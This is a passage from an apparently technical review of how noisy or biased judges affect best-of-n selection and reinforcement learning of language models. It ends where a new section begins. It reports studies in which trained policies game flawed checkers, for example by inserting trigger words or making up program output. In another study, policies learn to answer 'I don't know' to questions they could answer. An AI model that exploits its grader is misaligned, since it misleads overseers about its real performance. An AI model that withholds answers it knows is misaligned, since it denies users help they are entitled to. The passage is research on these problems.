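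Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. If the errors have a heavy tail, so that huge ones are uncommon but do occur, the gain can shrink as n grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 16 answers, the largest error is typically about 4.9 and the next largest about 3.1, so a much better answer can still outscore the one with the largest error. Among 10,000 answers, the two largest errors are typically about 120 and 77, while nearly all the answers are within 4 of average quality. The answer with the largest error then nearly always gets the highest score, and on average it is no better than an answer picked at random.

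The same problem can occur on a scale with a top mark, such as ten, even though the judge can't be wrong by 120. Suppose one answer in a hundred, regardless of quality, gets undeserved full marks. The judge ranks all other answers perfectly below full marks, and the system picks at random among those with full marks. The true gain is then 0.99ⁿ × m(n), which is 1.50 for 16 answers, 1.23 for 64 and 0.22 for 256. A developer who tested this judge only with small n would conclude that more samples help. Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result that the accuracy selection can reach depends on how the judge performs when its false positive rate is close to zero, and that tests with few samples can't predict this accuracy.

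### A model of learning from noisy verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do in GRPO when the judge only passes or fails answers. Their model follows p, the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong. On average, a right answer earns a reward equal to the true positive rate and a wrong one a reward equal to the false positive rate, so the difference between them is Youden's J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the difference in average advantage is:

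advantage gap = J / σ

If q is the share of all answers that pass, σ = √(q × (1 − q)). In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers then changes as follows, where η is the learning rate:

change in p per step = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The p² and (1 − p)² make learning slow when almost all answers are wrong or almost all are right. If the policy never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 and training can't help.

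Every term apart from J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, p does not change systematically, although it can still drift by chance. If J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts, independently for each answer, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

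| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the model predicted. Only the collapse at −0.1 may have had an additional cause. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero.

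### "Rate, not fate"

In Rad and colleagues' model, training with any positive J leads to the same result as training with a perfect judge, but takes longer.

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has a J of 0.6. If half of the policy's answers are wrong, this judge passes 60% of all answers, so σ is 0.49 and the advantage gap is 0.6 / 0.49 = 1.22. A perfect judge would pass 50%, for a σ of 0.50 and a gap of 2.00. The policy learns at 61% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. This ratio, 0.61, is also the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which limits the gain in best-of-n too. For graded scores with normally distributed errors, GRPO likewise shrinks the average advantage by a factor of √r.

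The delay gets worse as the policy improves. For this judge, the equation gives 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect judge to reduce wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and 3.0 times as many to reduce them from 50% to 1%. When a perfect judge scores a nearly perfect policy, the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes each remaining wrong answer count heavily. The noisy judge also fails 10% of the right answers, which keeps the standard deviation at 0.3 or above, so each wrong answer counts much less.

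In Rad and colleagues' experiment, every noisy run ended below the clean one after 1,410 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The researchers say the curves are consistent with a slower approach to the same result, but they don't claim to know where the curves would have ended. For a developer with a fixed budget, a long enough delay is as bad as never catching up.

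The equation also explains why the two judges with a J of 0.3 gave different results. At the start, about 87% of the policy's answers were wrong. The judge with only false negatives passed about 4% of all answers, so a pass was rare and informative, and the advantage gap was 1.55. The judge with only false positives passed 74%, and the gap was 0.68. Late in training, the judge with only false positives gives the larger gap, because a judge that fails right answers at random keeps σ high. Rad and colleagues present their result as support for this late-training prediction, but they seem to have measured the early stage, since both policies were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

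The better choice between two judges can therefore depend on the policy. If Leung and colleagues' two citation judges erred at random, the stricter GPT-OSS-120B would give the larger advantage gap for a policy that is wrong 90% of the time (1.99 against 1.68). The more lenient GPT-5.4-mini would give the larger gap for a policy that is wrong half the time (1.36 against 1.14).

### Flipping whole questions or single answers

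Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported the most striking tolerance of random error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, sampling four answers per question. They reversed the rewards for all four answers to a randomly chosen share of the questions, so that right answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, which corresponds to a J of 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, training failed.

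Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, was weaker than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow learning rather than collapse. But the equation describes only the average change. When a policy rarely gets a right answer, it receives little useful signal, and the random part of its updates may do lasting damage before that signal adds up.

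Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would only make useful rewards sparser, with little effect on the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two directly and found the opposite. The policies wrote 16 short Python programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. The table shows the best validation scores when each kind of flip had a 10% chance.

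| What each flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips that affected single programs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the single-program settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models.

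In GRPO, reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one, so a 10% chance of reversal leaves 80% of it. When individual verdicts flip instead, the spread of scores within the group also changes.

Suppose one of 16 answers is right and the reward is a pass or a fail. With correct verdicts, the gap between the right answer's advantage and the others' is 4.1. Reversing every verdict in 10% of groups lowers the average gap to 3.3. Flipping individual verdicts at a 10% rate lowers it to about 2.2, because the wrong passes increase σ. If all 16 answers are right, reversing every verdict has no effect because the rewards are still equal. Flipping individual verdicts at a 10% rate creates at least one false difference in 81% of such groups, and the policy then learns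 to avoid an answer that was right. As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only right answers.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the share of whole groups they reversed when training Qwen3 8B. Compared with clean training, the best score was 0.4 points lower with 20% of groups reversed, 2.1 points lower at 30% and 8.3 points lower at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. It covers variation between training runs but not the choice of the 90 validation problems. "Good enough" fairly describes the estimates up to 20%, but the data don't rule out a small loss.

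The model improved from 0.49 to 0.60 even when half of the groups were reversed. At that rate, the test results carried no information on average, but the policy also received a penalty, which was never reversed, whenever it failed to write a code block. Some of the improvement in the other runs may also have come from learning the format.

A language-model judge makes errors on individual answers, so the single-program results are more relevant. But a judge also tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) makes this objection to random-flip experiments in general, since the checkers used in practice are usually deterministic. If a judge wrongly fails the same answer every time, further passes through the data won't correct the mistake.

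### Why some experiments found much larger losses

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) flipped individual verdicts while training small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy in some of their runs.

| Policy and test | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
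| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.7 | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

The losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points across all the runs of this kind. J doesn't explain the whole range, because at a J of 0.3 one model lost almost nothing and another lost 27 points.

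The training setup is one reason for the large losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues used no such penalty in the experiments described above. The penalty pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Random error weakens the push, so training settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same result once it includes the penalty. With a penalty of fixed strength, random error therefore lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training, and training for longer doesn't help.

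El Mansouri and colleagues' main runs also lacked the usual cap on how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the cap in a short test raised the accuracy of the model trained with noise by about six points. The cap limits the damage a few wrong verdicts can do in one update, though it doesn't correct them.

Comparing losses in points can also be misleading, because clean training improved some models much more than others. Rad and colleagues' model gained 8 points from clean training and lost 4.8 of them, or 60%, to noise at a J of 0.3 when all the errors were false negatives. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model gained about 71 points from clean training and lost 3.8 of them, or about 5%, at a J of 0.2.

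Random error does little damage if the policy already gets a fair share of answers right, the training run is long, and the penalty is weak or absent. The same error rate can be harmful if any one of these conditions isn't met, so these results don't support a general rule such as "20% error is harmless".

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula removes the effect of random errors on the average reward:

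corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

For the judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 for a pass and −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.50 for a fail. The average corrected reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1 for a right answer and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as a perfect judge would give.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used Dr. GRPO, or replaced GRPO's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without noise. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.67 for this judge. This restores the average push toward right answers and its balance with the penalty, but it also enlarges the random part of each update by the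 same factor. Weakening the penalty and raising the learning rate should have a similar effect.

In tests with artificial noise, the correction recovered part of the lost accuracy. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. In one setting, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for clean rewards. Removing noise can't explain this improvement, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Another possibility is that the clean run would have benefited from larger rewards too.

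A real judge's error rates have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues did this for two reward models (models trained to score answers) by setting aside a fifth of the GSM8K training set, about 1,500 examples, and changing the numbers in half of the answers to make them wrong. The correction then raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO, and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a programming task with a much noisier reward model. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so error rates measured this way could be too low.

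Estimating J takes more labelled answers when the judge is worse. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 right and 2,400 wrong answers guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, with 95% confidence, if J is 0.6. If J is 0.2, the same guarantee requires about 22,000 of each.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method, by Cai and colleagues, which needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule-based checker.

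Both methods assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang found no significant benefit when the error depended on the question. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' method failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't identify which questions have the wrong key. No published test of either method covers errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

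### Why gains with Qwen models are weak evidence

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, even though J is zero for such rewards and the policy should learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

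Researchers disagree about why random rewards produced gains. Shao and colleagues think the cap on updates strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Chen and colleagues calculate that the cap's effect is too small to carry a useful signal. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model instead, and they also found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

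Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the MATH-500 test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is good evidence that contamination inflates some of the published results, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out memorised answers.

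Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model that tolerated 40% reversed rewards, by rewarding phrases such as "first I need to" without checking whether its answers were right. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, close to the 72.0% reached with noisy verdicts, but later declined because the model kept rethinking its answers until it ran out of space. The model evidently had much of the ability already, and almost any reward that encouraged step-by-step reasoning could bring it out. The 72.0% score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the small amount of correct information in the noisy rewards.

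Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. They recommend that researchers test more than one model family, use problems published after the model's training data was collected, and include a run with random rewards for comparison. If that run improves as much as the run with a noisy judge, the experiment provides little evidence about how much judge error training can tolerate.

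## What systematic judge error does to training

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but a systematic error can become more frequent if the policy learns to produce the feature that triggers it. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the result.

### When a higher score means lower quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, which served as the imperfect judges.

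Gao and colleagues then used best-of-n or PPO to raise the score from one of these judges. The judge's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and later fell. They call this overoptimisation.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers and is zero if the policies are identical. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

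KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the true reward of the starting policy counts as zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly the judge's errors pull it down later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples. With 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the true reward is back to 0.75, the same as with six samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

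The true reward peaked higher with larger judges. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Penalising this divergence had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

If a judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would rise whenever the judge's score did, as in the best-of-n formula for random error. Because the true reward fell instead, the judges must have had errors of another kind, such as rare but very large ones or systematic ones, though we can't tell which from the curves.

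*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A parabola in d fit about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one, in which K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons used to train the judge:

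achievable true gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

M comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, and the best of many normally distributed values improves very slowly as their number grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the best value by only 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation mostly exploits the judge's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. The rule fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest judge. They used best-of-n and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, and did not train any policies.

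### Planting errors in a correct checker

These curves describe averages and don't show which features of the answers the policy exploited. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to a correct checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each.

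Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes almost no errors throughout. In delayed training, the true reward lags behind the ideal curve but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, the true reward rises but settles at a clearly lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows the share of single answers that were right on 500 new questions after training.

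| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delayed |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
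| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%, so even the plateaus look like progress. But some of Qwen's rise to 64.3% may reflect more decisive answers rather than better arithmetic, because untrained Qwen already got 53.3% right when it sampled its words less randomly.

A plateau occurs because the error makes the reward too easy to get. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so the scores within each group were equal and gave GRPO no training signal. Youden's J can therefore start close to 1 and fall to 0 during a single run. Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors treats J as a constant, so it can't predict this.

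Gupta and Joshi report that real judges have accepted answers with no content, and that policies have found such answers during training, so the trigger words are less artificial than they may look.

### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

The policies adopted a style of answer that went with the trigger word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. In one example, it reported −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637.

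Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They sample answers from the untrained policy, calculate each answer's advantage as a correct checker would, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = mean true advantage of the answers containing the trigger

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question, four right and four wrong. A correct checker gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Two phrases each occur in four of the answers:

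| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers containing it | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong answers containing it | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional advantage | (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5 | (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5 |
| Accuracy of answers containing it | 75% | 25% |

Now suppose the checker accepts every answer containing one of these phrases, and the policy learns to use that phrase every time. If answers with the phrase are correct as often as before, accuracy rises from 50% to 75% with phrase A and falls to 25% with phrase B. Every answer now passes, so training no longer corrects the remaining mistakes.

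Egashira and colleagues tested the idea by training OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
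| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. These phrases were correlated with correct answers, so training increased both. Starting frequency mattered much more for phrases with a negative conditional advantage. "Reason step by" came to dominate the outputs, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common at the start and did almost no harm.

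A likely reason is that the phrase competed with correct arithmetic as a way to earn the reward. OLMo answered about 16% of questions correctly at the start, so a phrase in 13% of its answers produced nearly as many passes as correct arithmetic did. A phrase in 6% produced far fewer, and the model used it less as its arithmetic improved. All 51 phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training, so the experiment can't show whether a much rarer phrase would take over the model's answers in a longer run.

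A trigger does no harm if the policy never produces it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word during training and learned almost as if the checker were correct. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The policy exploited ranges around 300 tokens the most, which is about how long answers were under a correct checker.

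Making the error less consistent reduced the damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the word at all. A wrong answer containing "python" earns as much reward as a right one if the checker always accepts it, but only half as much on average if the checker accepts it half the time, so correct arithmetic then earns more. The most harmful version of the checker, which accepted "python" every time, had perfect intra-rater reliability on those answers.

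These results come from very simple errors on one kind of task. The main patterns held over three repetitions and also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but details varied. For example, the instruction-trained Qwen model mostly collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, while the others plateaued.

### Narrow errors and wrongful rejections

Egashira and colleagues also cut the range of accepted near misses in half, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

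Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers are spread evenly within 5 of whatever value it aims at. If the policy aims at 100, a checker that accepts anything from 90 to 110 passes every answer, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from 100 or make it more precise. A checker that accepts only 100 to 110 passes half of the answers if the policy aims at 100 and all of them if it aims at 105. This checker accepts a narrower range of wrong answers, but it rewards overestimating.

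Wrongful rejections did less damage in these experiments. If a checker rejects some correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, the policy can earn a reward only by answering correctly. It first learns to avoid whatever causes the rejections and then improves much as usual.

In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which was nearly all of them at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words to its answers, which confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic, but after a longer delay than with the formula format.

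A delay can still hurt the final result in a run of fixed length. When the checker rejected right answers without the common formula format, OLMo ended at 84.6%, almost nine points below the ideal run. Errors can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. When the checker both rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the trigger word, while OLMo collapsed.

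### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some systematic errors raise the reward without doing measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors in MBPP, a widely used set of Python exercises. Each exercise has only about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. The extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of these exercises, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the added tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang chose the main analysis in advance. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But on 292 other exercises graded with the stricter tests, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower.

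The policy didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and found that about half were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the stricter tests or how they were run.

Before training, the models already produced most of the wrong outputs they produced afterward. Sixteen of these earlier programs per exercise were enough to predict fairly well where the errors would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between predicted and actual error.

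A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless for the next. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the word "python" worked on every question, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the others. Passing even a weak test also requires a program that mostly works, which is much harder than writing a single word. Where the policy wrote both right and wrong programs that passed, they earned the same reward, so the comparison within the group didn't favour the wrong ones.

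The result doesn't mean that leaky tests are safe in general. The models were small and trained for 400 steps, though the errors didn't grow in an extension to 800 steps either. Even the models trained on the stricter tests improved by only about two or three points on the other exercises, so there was little improvement for a bad reward to undo. A loss of 0.74 points, the upper end of the interval, would be about a third of that improvement.

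### Eleven rejections and a lost category

The wrongful rejections in Egashira and colleagues' experiments were mostly temporary, but Yue and Vance (2026) found lasting ones in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others to test the model.

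Yue and Vance used judges that return the probability that an answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the policy learned to answer every question. To teach the policy to admit ignorance, they had to make the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Qwen3.5-9B judge's threshold was then about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had rated 0.96.

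Seventeen training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Yue and Vance asked for the capitals of other former states. Llama now answered "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions it could answer correctly before training. It still answered 99% of the questions about present-day countries that it could answer correctly before. Training hadn't erased the knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

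Strictness alone explains only part of this. When random rejections made Llama say "I don't know" equally often, it refused about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts on the training questions, changed only how many of the twelve it rejected, and trained both policies again:

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals refused by Llama | Known capitals refused by Qwen |
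| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, but every run in which the grader rejected all twelve answers was worse than every run in which it rejected none. The effect also occurred with a much more lenient grader setting, which accepted as many answers as an answer key would. At that setting, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

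Egashira and colleagues' policies could avoid a wrongful rejection by changing the format or language of their answers, but Llama couldn't change whether a question was about a former state. If a judge accepts one right answer in twelve, answering correctly earns 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. Refusing therefore gave Llama the highest average reward, and it also refused questions it had never seen.

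The policies were often more extreme than their judges. When Llama named a capital correctly, one judge still rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day countries. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones, which is close to a rule of refusing the first group and answering the second.

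The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know". Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to. Policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often refused 26.6. The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused, but not how many. In the lenient test, Llama said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of new questions, whether it had kept the former-state capitals or lost nearly all of them.

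A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies refused to name 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but shared the error. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

### What carries over to new questions

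Yue and Vance found that the effect of wrongly *accepted* answers was mostly limited to the questions on which the judge had accepted them. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. This fits Zhang's result, because a leaky test also accepts a particular wrong answer to a particular exercise.

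Errors about the form of an answer carry over to new questions. A grader that rewarded long answers made the policy write long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Errors triggered by "Certainly" and "python" carry over in the same way. The policy can apply an error to new questions if it can recognise the trigger in the question or reproduce it in the answer.

The judge's knowledge carried over much less than its biases. Even training with an answer key corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. The policies mainly learned when to trust their own answers. Yue and Vance tested whether they could learn this without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

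Policies trained on their own earlier votes did about as well on new questions as those trained with an answer key. Their true reward was 0.2 points lower on average on a 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They refused to answer only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals they had known.

This works only if the policy's agreement with itself is a good sign that it is right. On one set of questions, Qwen was so overconfident that an answer needed 29 of 32 votes to have an even chance of being right, and the self-graded policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but choosing the threshold requires some questions with known answers. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet, also beat the policy's own vote by 2.0 points, and the policies trained with it kept all the capitals.

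Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training, which probably matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that instead used the current policy's majority answer as the answer key. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

It isn't clear how widely the lost-category result applies. Yue and Vance found the same effect in a second category, questions asking which country a place is in, but both categories come from one set of short factual questions. A single attempt with a different task, about refusing requests, couldn't test the effect because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

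### Judges get worse as the policy gets better

A judge's error rate can also rise without any exploitation, simply because the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% for the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

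Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong solution looks like a good one. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to the strong model failing only on the hardest problems.

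The judges recognised correct answers slightly more easily when stronger models had written them, but less easily when the problems were difficult. They often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers throughout training, while its false positive rate rises from 32% to 83%. J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. Even if the errors were random, Rad and colleagues' advantage gap would shrink from 65% of a perfect judge's, when half of the policy's answers are wrong, to 15%, when a tenth are wrong and the remaining mistakes are hardest to find.

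A stronger judge may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering solutions from strong models with GPT-4o instead of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved the results only a little. They compared separate, finished models, though, and a policy in training may change differently. Gupta and Joshi found little direct measurement of judge error over the course of training, and recommend that researchers report it on the policy's own answers at the start and end.

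## What happened when models were trained against real AI judges

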